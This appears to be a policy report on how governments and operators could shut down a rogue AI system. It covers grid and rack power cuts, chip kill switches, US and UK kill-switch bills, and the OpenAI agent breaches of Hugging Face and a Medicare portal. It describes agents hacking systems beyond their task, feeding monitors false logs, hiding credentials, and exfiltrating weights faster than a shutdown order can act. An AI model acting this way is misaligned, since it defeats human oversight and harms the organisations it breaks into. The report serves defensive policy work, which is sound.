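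The test for returning a withdrawn model to service can be simple. If an independent tester makes 300 varied attempts with the reported technique and all fail, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such attempts succeed, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The order could require that result, name the tester, and limit how many harmless requests the repaired model may refuse. The outcome could be published without revealing the technique. The order should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, unless the government renews it and gives reasons, so that the developer does not have to prove its model safe against an unstated standard.

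## Cutting compute and electricity to a data centre

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline in an evening because it ran the model itself and obeyed the order. If a developer cannot or will not stop a system, the authorities' remaining option is a compute shutoff, which means cutting the system's access to servers, network or electricity. Cutting electricity looks like the surest of these, since no AI runs without it, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully do so quickly enough. They described disconnecting a site from the grid as "at best a weak backstop".

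### Six steps, with the grid last

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses to an out-of-control system in order of escalation. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
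| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and cancelling of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds passwords or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
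| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | Many private firms have to act, one missed route is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent finds servers abroad |

Cutting power from the grid matters only if every control above it has failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen: the developer does not want to act, it cannot act, the system has turned the developer's own passwords and monitoring against it, or people cannot agree in time that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. The last can also happen without any such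 interference. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff had an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, but they let the test continue.

### A customised agent on leased servers

The white paper's main example is a moderately dangerous system. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a closed frontier model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, where many customers rent space, power and network connections from the building's owner. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but the model's developer has no control over the customised agent or its servers.

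Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It then starts extracting payments that look like consulting fees, and adapts faster than the victims' defenders. The firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual because the agent feeds it false logs.

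Monitoring, cancelling credentials and a shutdown by the developer have all failed at this point, but the hardware is in an identifiable building. Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose this middle case because they expect that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency.

In a footnote, they limit the example to agents that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere, and accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work on one that can. The agent in their example may not meet this condition. Its weights are on servers that the firm leases, and an agent able to forge the firm's logs might well be able to read the weights too. It has also had weeks inside the systems of a few hundred organisations. Most hospitals own no computer that could run such a model, but the agent needs to find only one victim that does. A power cut may therefore be both necessary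 and sufficient in fewer cases than the example suggests.

Even within that range, Colgan and colleagues find five ways a power order could fail, including difficulty locating the agent's hardware, backup power on the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid do not provide for immediately cutting off an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic route is a court order, and the agent could copy itself while the judge considers the request. Lawmakers in Washington, London and California have taken up the separate dispute over who should have the authority to cut power faster.

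### What a host can switch off

A cloud provider can act more precisely than a utility. Its customers mostly rent virtual machines, simulated computers that share physical hardware, and the provider's software starts and stops them. The provider's staff can stop one customer's machines, disconnect them from the network, cancel the account's access keys and keep the disks as evidence. These steps take minutes once somebody has decided to act, and other customers on the same hardware need not notice.

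The difficulty is knowing which machines to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across many of them, so no single switch would stop it. Suspending an account stops only what runs under that account, so an agent with stolen passwords for ten other customers could keep running under their accounts.

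A colocation operator usually cannot log in to its customers' servers, but it controls their electricity. Many data centres feed their racks (the cabinets that hold the servers) through power strips that staff can switch off from a control room. Cutting the supply there, rather than at the substation, keeps the other tenants online. It also prevents the batteries and generators from keeping the agent running, because the switch sits between the backup power and the servers.

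Cutting compute or electricity to a data centre takes only ordinary technology. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades measures for stopping AI by how ready they are. It gives data-centre controls, such as off switches for chips and limits on the connections between them, the highest grade, meaning that no technological hurdle stands in the way. It also describes shutting down a rogue system as relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres. In the white paper's example, the best place to cut the power is therefore the rack, but the operator has no reason to act within the hour against a paying customer whose account looks normal.

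### How long a data centre runs without the grid

Data centres are built to keep running through a power cut. When the grid supply fails, batteries power the servers for some minutes while diesel generators start and take over. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

Data centres can switch to backup power automatically on a large scale. ZURB's newsletter item *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes a power line failure outside Washington, after which data centres switched to backup together and took 3.1 gigawatts of demand off the grid in about 30 seconds, twice as much as in a similar event in 2024. Ordering a utility to cut the power would trigger the same automatic switch, and the AI agent would keep running.

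How long a site could keep running after its electricity was cut depends on its generator fuel. The Uptime Institute, which rates data centres for reliability, asks for enough fuel on site to run at full load for 12 hours. If a utility cut off a site with exactly that reserve and the operator did not cooperate, the agent could send 54 copies of the weights over a fast line before the generators stopped, at 800 seconds for each one-terabyte copy. If the operator switched off three-quarters of the servers to save fuel, the reserve would last nearly two days. Deliveries by tanker lorry could keep the generators running indefinitely unless somebody blocked them.

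Some new sites will not depend on the grid. *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026) reports that Caterpillar is installing 4 gigawatts of gas generators for one data-centre campus in Utah, more than the city of Austin uses. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines for its own sites. It also cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that if data centres kept growing at the present rate without drawing more power from the grid, up to 58 per cent of their power would have to come from other sources.

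Other sites use their own generators only while they wait for a full grid connection, an arrangement that RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* calls bridge power. A utility has nothing to disconnect at such a site. Piped gas does not run out after 12 hours either, so a shutdown order would have to name the gas supplier or the person who can close the valve.

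### The Texas rule for grid emergencies

Texas already has a law for quickly cutting off large electricity users, though its purpose is to prevent blackouts. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers sites that use 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 31 December 2025 must first have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply during "firm load shed", the stage of a power shortage when the grid operator orders utilities to disconnect customers.

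The Texas threshold is high for this purpose, because many large data centres are probably below it. Harvard researchers studied 403 of the largest US data centres, which together used 82 terawatt-hours of electricity over the year to April 2025, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some*. That is an average of about 23 megawatts per site, though sites vary widely and need more at their peak. The equipment rule also exempts existing sites of any size.

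The notice periods suit a power shortage, which grid operators can often predict. Texas is setting up a voluntary scheme that pays large users to cut their demand and gives them at least 24 hours' notice. Sites must also tell the grid operator if their backup generators could cover at least half their power needs. In an emergency, the operator can direct these sites, on reasonable notice, to run the generators or use less power.

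That last rule means the law can't be relied on to shut down AI. The grid operator only needs a data centre to stop drawing power from the grid, so the owner can switch to diesel, keep every server running and still comply in full.

Texas's requirement that a new site install cut-off equipment before it connects is still worth copying, because nobody then has to design the equipment during an emergency. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes similar measures, such as requiring physical shutdown mechanisms and regulating private generation that would bypass grid controls. An AI version of the Texas rule would have to make sites install and test a switch behind the generators. It would also have to cover sites far smaller than 75 megawatts, because an agent needs so little hardware.

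### Why one server can be enough

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Producing one token with the finished model takes about 2*N*, so training takes as much computation as producing 3*D* tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which makes training each one equivalent to producing about 45 trillion. An agent writing 100 tokens a second would need more than 14,000 years to produce that many.

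A running model needs enough memory to hold its weights. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 processors has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough for a one-terabyte model, and draws about 10 kilowatts. A standby generator for a large house could power it. The server would use about 1/2,300 of the electricity in an average data centre from the Harvard study.

This is why Colgan and colleagues stress that the sites able to run a system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. The number of large sites alone has more than doubled since the Harvard study, and companies have planned or begun about 2,000 more. Investigators might detect a secret training run from an unusual electricity bill, but to find one agent they would have to trace its network traffic to an internet address and ask the host which customer was using it. Barnett and colleagues expect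 this to work if a rogue system has spread to only a few data centres, but they think finding every copy could be "effectively impossible" if copies are running on home computers or a botnet.

### Chips that report their location or switch themselves off

Several researchers have proposed building the controls into the chips. A chip's location could be checked by timing its response to a query from a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to travel both ways, so a chip that returns a signed answer within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This is precise enough to show that a chip has not been moved to another continent, which is the main use governments have had in mind, but much too coarse to identify the building it is in. To be useful in an emergency, the check would have to be combined with a register of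 where each chip should be.

A chip could be disabled remotely in two ways. It might shut down when it received an off signal, but an agent that controlled the surrounding server could block the signal. Or it might need a fresh digital licence at regular intervals and stop when the last one expired, in which case blocking messages would only hasten the shutdown. With 24-hour licences, however, a chip could run for up to a day after the authorities refused to renew its licence. Shorter licences would act faster, but if the licensing service broke down for an hour, every honest user's chips could stop as well.

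In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-based location tracking and hardware-based restrictions their lowest grade, for technology that lacks even working prototypes. Location checks have since advanced. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that can help show where customers' chips are. Nvidia opposes kill switches in its chips, partly because hackers could use them. The company has a commercial interest in making this objection, but the objection is serious, because whoever stole the signing key for such a system could switch off chips that hospitals, banks and the defenders' own AI models depend on.

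Even a perfect design would take years to matter, because only new chips would have it. Switches on the racks could go into existing data centres much sooner.

### The other tenants

Cutting power to a whole building stops the work of everyone who uses it, whereas a bank that borrows from the central bank does not take cash away from other banks. By the estimate above, the cut would switch off about 2,300 times as much equipment as the agent was using. Gianluca Guidi, who led the Harvard study, told CBS News that every email, posted photo and streamed show goes through buildings like these. In the white paper's scenario, one of the agent's victims might be a hospital that keeps its patient records two racks away.

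Some tenants could move their work to another site, but spare capacity is scarce. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that demand for AI computing exceeds supply and warns that disruption at AI data centres can spread to other critical infrastructure.

Cutting power to data centres can also disrupt the grid. According to ZURB, the 3.1-gigawatt switch to backup made lights flicker from Virginia to Chicago. One average data centre is too small to do this, since it would take more than 130 of them to reach 3.1 gigawatts. An order that covered a whole region at once would need the grid operator's help to stage the cuts.

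This favours cutting power at the rack, or at least giving the other tenants time to save their work. But the delay would also give the agent time to act, and an agent that reads the operator's email would see the warning. An operator that fears lawsuits from a hundred customers will wait for a court order. It might act within minutes if the government had promised beforehand to cover the customers' losses from a shutdown made in good faith. The promise would have to depend on some evidence of an emergency, or operators could use it to pass the cost of ordinary outages on to the taxpayer.

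### If the system has already spread

Cutting off a single data centre does not stop a system that is running in many countries. In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND published a preliminary study of three extreme measures against a rogue AI spread across the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to counter the rogue system.

An electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and AI tools used against the rogue system are all poor options. The pulse would come from nuclear explosions high above the earth and would damage power grids and electronics over vast areas. People below would lose water, hospitals and communications, whether or not the AI had been running there. An internet shutdown would halt payments and supply chains. It could also be practically impossible, according to 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, a summary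 of the study, because the internet has so many cables and so much built-in redundancy. The AI tools would do the least physical damage at first, but the rogue system might turn them to its own advantage, and nobody could predict the consequences.

Barnett and colleagues list similar last resorts for systems that have escaped from data centres, and say it is unclear whether shutting down such a system is technically feasible. These studies are mostly useful as a warning about timing, because each copy that leaves the first data centre makes the next response more destructive and less likely to work.

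### When a shutoff can do the central bank's job

A central bank supplies what is missing, whereas a shutoff takes away the computing power that the agent cannot do without. It can be just as decisive, provided that the authorities know where the system is running, that it is running nowhere else, and that it cannot restart elsewhere before the order takes effect. The last requirement is a race:

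time to find + time to decide + time to cut off < time to restart elsewhere

Stopping AI systems has taken hours even in favourable cases. OpenAI needed five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping agents on its own machines, and Anthropic took about nine hours from the government's phone call to shut down Fable 5. A contested court order could take days. An agent can copy a terabyte of weights out over a fast line in just over 13 minutes, although it also needs a suitable machine at the other end. If it already has one, even OpenAI's five and a half hours is about 25 times too long.

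Operators can increase the time an agent would need to send its weights out by limiting outgoing traffic with equipment the agent does not control. Developers can slow a thief in the same way. At 10 million bits a second, the weights would take more than nine days to leave, which might give even a court time to act. Many uses could tolerate the limit because text is compact: at about four bytes per token, the line could still carry some 300,000 tokens a second. The limit would be a real burden for firms whose agents send large files, and one unguarded route would make it ineffective, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped through the software store.

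An agent can be restarted without a copy of the weights if it runs on a model that several companies offer online. It needs only its instructions, its notes and a password for another account. Those might fill a few megabytes, which would pass through the same limited line in seconds. The customised agent in the white paper is easier to contain in this respect, because its weights exist only on the firm's servers. To stop an agent that uses a public model, every company offering that model would have to be ready to block the agent at the same time and agree in advance on how to recognise it.

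## Who may order a shutdown: proposals in Washington, London and California

A shutoff that has to take effect within hours needs somebody with clear authority to order it. US law gives nobody that authority over AI systems, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export rule against Anthropic instead. President Trump's executive order on advanced AI, signed a week earlier, did not name anyone who could halt a deployment, as Perez points out. Proposals in Washington, London and California would create a standing power to order a shutdown, but none was law by late November 2026.

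### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would make the largest AI companies keep the technical means to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to stop those systems in an emergency.

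The bill has two coverage tests. The computing power used to develop the system must have been worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This second test could leave out the newest models. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the revenue must come from a single model, Anthropic would have had no duties for Fable before 2027. Counting the revenue of all a company's large models together would avoid this gap. The department could settle which reading applies, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that.

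A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off all its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When it writes the detailed rules, the department must consider a graduated scheme, with milder steps such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Anthropic happened to have Opus 4.8 ready as a fallback when it withdrew Fable, and such a rule could make having a fallback compulsory.

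The emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which can be any of the following:

- A system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

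Only unintended conduct has to cause harm to count as a loss of control. A hospital system that ignored an instruction and hurt nobody could arguably qualify, so the Secretary of Homeland Security would have wide discretion.

The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and can then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company has to preserve the model's weights and logs, warn its users and confirm that it has obeyed. It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

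Fines run up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's other rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company earning the minimum $500 million a year from the system would lose that amount in 25 days. But the department must hold a hearing before it fines anyone, so the fines would put no immediate pressure on a company that refused to comply. To apply immediate pressure, the department could ask the Attorney General to sue.

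Descriptions of the bill make the power sound broader than it is. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described orders against models that the government considers too dangerous. The sponsors' press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the text that Lieu's office posted, the Secretary can give an order only after an incident. Amazon's warning about Fable's safeguards would probably not have been enough for an order, because nobody had reported an incident of these kinds.

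On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted a vote before the Congress ended on 3 January 2027. Without one, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not have applied to that attack. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test when they broke in. Broadband Breakfast also points out that the bill concerns systems a company offers to others, whereas OpenAI had not released the main model involved.

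The posted text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's admission, so its drafters could not have had the breach in mind when they wrote the exclusion. They had good reason to include it, because developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests to study it. If every test in which a model hid something counted as an emergency, companies would have a reason to test less.

The department could still argue that the attack was covered. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and agents that have reached the open internet are no longer in one. OpenAI could reply that the test was still running and that the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined. The argument about the unreleased model is weaker, because a few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Congress could remove most of the doubt by specifying that the exclusion ends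 as soon as a system acts on a computer outside the test environment.

Even a clearer definition might not have brought the department in soon enough. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If OpenAI had treated its alert of 27 June as a covered incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

### A British switch for data centres

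In Britain, the proposed power would apply to data centres as well as AI systems. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, told the House of Commons on 2 June 2026 that the country had no "big red button" for a dangerous data centre (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). Working with the campaign group ControlAI, he had proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other MPs from several parties backed the amendment.

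The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let regulations give the Secretary of State, a government minister, the power to order a shutdown. Data centres that train or run AI would have to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before they could restart.

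| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of the four kinds of incident, outside testing | A compromised computer network, with an AI system as a cause and a catastrophic risk |
| Evidence | The Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that the emergency exists |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of State |
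| Target | The company that offers the system | A data centre, or an AI system that it runs |
| Review | Reconsideration by the department, then a federal appeals court | A report to Parliament within seven days; the High Court can review enforcement measures |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | A criminal offence, and officials may close the premises |
| Rule for ending the order | None | The site must report the incident and reduce the risk of another before restarting |

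The British amendment has the better rule for restarting, although it does not specify how much a site would have to fix or who would check. It also applies the order to the site that houses the hardware, which would help if the company running the system was uncooperative. However, one order could switch off the systems of every tenant in a shared building.

The amendment's provisions on challenging an order are less generous than press reports suggested. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* said that operators would get as much notice as possible and could go to the High Court. The amendment requires the minister to give written notice and explain this right only after using enforcement powers, such as closing an operator's premises. An operator that obeyed the original order at once would get neither the notice nor the explanation. The High Court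 could award compensation, but also only in enforcement cases, which would give operators a reason to resist.

Sobel wanted the power to cover "superintelligent AI" under development in British data centres, and to apply when there was enough evidence that something would go wrong. The amendment does not clearly do either, because it requires that a network already be compromised and that the AI system responsible be one that a substantial number of people in the UK, or the operators of essential services, can use. A company's secret model would not meet the second condition, nor would most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

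The same wording could exclude the customised agent in Colgan and colleagues' example, because nobody has made it available to the hospitals and utilities it breaks into. The American bill probably wouldn't cover the firm that runs it either, because the firm is too small and does not offer the agent to others. Both drafts use a system's commercial reach as a guide to its danger, which works badly for systems that companies keep for their own use.

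### Why ministers refused, and what they proposed instead

The Commons passed the bill on 16 June without Sobel's amendment. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones then proposed a similar power, calling it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government opposed it on the grounds that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", as quoted in Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Hale (2026) reported the refusal on 14 September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, under a headline that identified US-built systems as the real danger.

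A British shutdown power could not stop a model running in Virginia, which is a good reason not to rely on it. But it could still be useful, even if ministers could shut down only a single data centre. An attacker could rent computers there, and shutting them down might then be the quickest way to stop the attack.

A more practical difficulty is that a shutdown power limited to regulated sites would miss small ones. The bill regulates independent data centres starting at 1 megawatt, and those that companies run for their own use starting at 10 megawatts. A server that can run a one-terabyte model draws about 10 kilowatts, so a company could have nearly 1,000 of them on its own site and still be below the 10-megawatt threshold.

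The government moved some way towards the critics' position in October. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that on 12 October the government promised to look at strengthening the bill against AI risks, while the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute worked on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. A week later the government proposed its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation.

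Smith (2026) is more critical in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She describes a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and penalise those that refuse. An American developer could come under the rules if a British power company used its model. Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine the clause and that regulation already slows access to AI models. She cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US. That figure predates the clause, so it shows only that further delay is a real risk.

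Powers to inspect and test could help officials discover a danger, but the officials would still have to persuade somebody to switch the system off. In early November, the *NCSC Annual Review* from the trade association techUK still described the legislation as a bill.

### California's proposal

In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in November 2026, proposes a shutdown power for the state, along with ideas about incident reports and auditors. Its recommendations have no legal force.

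Under the proposal, a company would have to obey a shutdown order immediately, while a court reviewed it. This sequence is right for a fast emergency, because an agent could copy itself during a hearing. If the order were mistaken, the company would bear all the losses until the court ruled, so the speed of the review is important.

Officials would also have to choose the least restrictive measure. In the Fable case, they might have told Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model while specialists tested Amazon's findings. Most users would have noticed little change. But when an attack is still spreading, officials cannot try the mildest measure first and wait to see whether it works, so the rule would have to require the least restrictive measure they reasonably expect to work in the time available.

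The report concedes that an order to the developer, as it proposes, does not reach models on outside servers. The American bill has the same weakness because it applies to the company that offers the system. An order covering the building that houses the servers, as in Sobel's amendment, could work if officials were able to identify the building.

Congress could also restrict what California may do. Broadband Breakfast describes a rival federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list covers the reports and audits that would supply evidence for a shutdown order, but not the order itself. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, outlined a version on 19 November that would preserve state laws with stronger protections for people than the federal rules.

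### What 1,400 incidents show about stopping

Whether lawmakers should focus on authority or on equipment depends on why people have failed to stop harmful systems. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, provides some evidence. He surveyed AI incidents and found no stop in about 80 per cent of cases. He kept 1,213 of some 1,400 incidents, and two language models from different laboratories classified them independently, under a procedure he had fixed in advance.

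Among the cases where a stop had been possible, he found that those involving false information, economic losses or harm to society mostly lacked legal authority or an institution to use it, while those involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. On this evidence, the first half of the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires companies to build the means, would do more about agents than the second half, which lets an official give orders.

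Selective reporting may skew the 80 per cent figure, because a system that somebody stopped early may never have made the news. Two language models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. The figure also does not measure how often emergency responses fail, because the incidents range from bad information to injuries. The split between legal and technical causes is more useful, but it relies on the models to judge whether a stop was possible, which is harder than judging whether one happened.

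Perez also found that only seven of forty AI governance instruments have binding requirements to stop a system. This finding is easier to check because anyone can read the texts. Even some of the seven do not identify who should stop the system. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but that requirement does not specify who has to press it or on what evidence.

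A death on an escalator shows how much it can matter whether stopping a machine is someone's job. On 27 February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Surveillance video showed riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Everyone present was able and allowed to stop the escalator, but nobody was specifically responsible for doing so. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position when they received the June alert.

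Perez therefore wants a duty to maintain a way of stopping an agent at every point where one is possible, along with emergency authority over infrastructure such as cloud services and data centres. He would also require fallbacks that do not depend on AI, in case a stop fails. His proposal covers more than either legislative draft, but it would also cost more, because many companies would have to maintain and practise shutdowns they might never need.

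### Should one official have the power?

The best argument for a standing power to order a shutdown is that officials will act in a serious emergency even without that power. They will use whichever existing law fits best, as Lutnick did with export controls, and companies will learn the rules only during the emergency.

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act defined the Fed's emergency lending power long before 2008, so the Fed did not need a new law to lend to AIG. But nobody had defined when a loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the lender, so the section did not prevent the argument over Lehman Brothers. "Proportionate" in the AI Kill Switch Act and "reasonable grounds" in the British amendment could cause similar disputes. The department could reduce this risk by publishing worked examples in advance of incidents that would justify slowing a system, suspending one capability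 or shutting everything down.

Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who decides, what gets shut off and when that is justified. The American and British proposals do name a decision-maker, but the American bill gives one department too many roles. Homeland Security would decide that an incident had happened, order the shutdown, check compliance, hear the company's first appeal and impose the fines. An order could also include suspending an account that the Secretary had identified as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company or silence a group of its users could use an incident that hurt nobody as grounds for an order. The bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it, and exempts what companies submit from freedom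 of information law.

Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm it would do and *C* the cost of a shutdown that would certainly prevent that harm. The shutdown is worth ordering when *pH* is greater than *C*. If the harm is 100 times the cost, officials should act on any chance above 1 per cent. Even honest officials who follow this rule correctly may therefore order many shutdowns that turn out to have been unnecessary, and companies will be less willing to cooperate after each one unless somebody pays for their losses.

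False alarms do less harm when shutdowns are shorter. If a two-day shutdown does 1 unit of harm and would prevent 100, it is justified when the probability of the emergency is above 1 per cent. If the harm from a shutdown grows in proportion to its length, one as long as Fable's 18-day outage does 9 units, and the threshold rises to 9 per cent. Neither the American bill nor the British amendment puts a time limit on orders. A two-day limit, renewable on better evidence, would let officials act early on a weak warning without committing users to weeks of disruption.

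If copies of the system may be running abroad, it takes a higher chance of real danger to justify a shutdown. With only a one-in-ten chance that the system is running nowhere else, a shutdown prevents on average a tenth as much harm as it would if there were no copies, so the two-day order is worth giving only if the chance of real danger is above 10 per cent. This is the sound part of the British government's objection. It is strongest for a system that has already spread and barely applies to one whose weights are still on a single developer's servers.

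The disruption also depends on who loses the service. The American bill at least requires the department to consider damage to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and companies to notify users of an order. A hospital would need the warning early enough to switch to a backup that its staff had already tried.

One way to combine speed with some protection against abuse would be to let a named official order a shutdown for two days and require an independent panel or a judge to approve anything longer. The official could act before proving the case, but would have to show the reviewer evidence by the second evening. The developer holds much of that evidence in its logs and test results, so the plan would work only if the official could get access to them in time.

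## The Medicare portal breach and emergency access to developers' systems

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the government on 10 September. Until then, the government did not know that anything had happened, so it had no reason to ask OpenAI for its logs.

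### What the agent opened

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model had to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents that the government released on 23 November, reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and found that the server would carry out instructions sent through its public page without requiring an account or password.

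The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened anyone's medical records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But OpenAI's account of what the agent took changed. Its email of 10 September said the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and written a small test file. The email also said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, and a briefing for ministers repeated this on 18 September. Later that month, OpenAI published a statement listing credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. An agency that learns late that credentials were taken may leave its passwords unchanged, and anyone with a working password can still get in after the agency repairs the original flaw.

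Marles also said that the agents' contact with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI described one of those cases differently, saying its agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health reporting system. It could not tell whether outsiders should have been able to see the results. Australia was relying on OpenAI for most of its information about what the agents had done.

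### Why the portal stayed open for 88 days

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September. Until then, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

| Stage, in Australian time | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach early on 19 June until OpenAI had recorded it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days |
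| From the email until the portal went offline | Five and a half days |

Nobody noticed the breach in the first stage. OpenAI began looking through its old training and test runs only after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the second stage to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. In testimony quoted by Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

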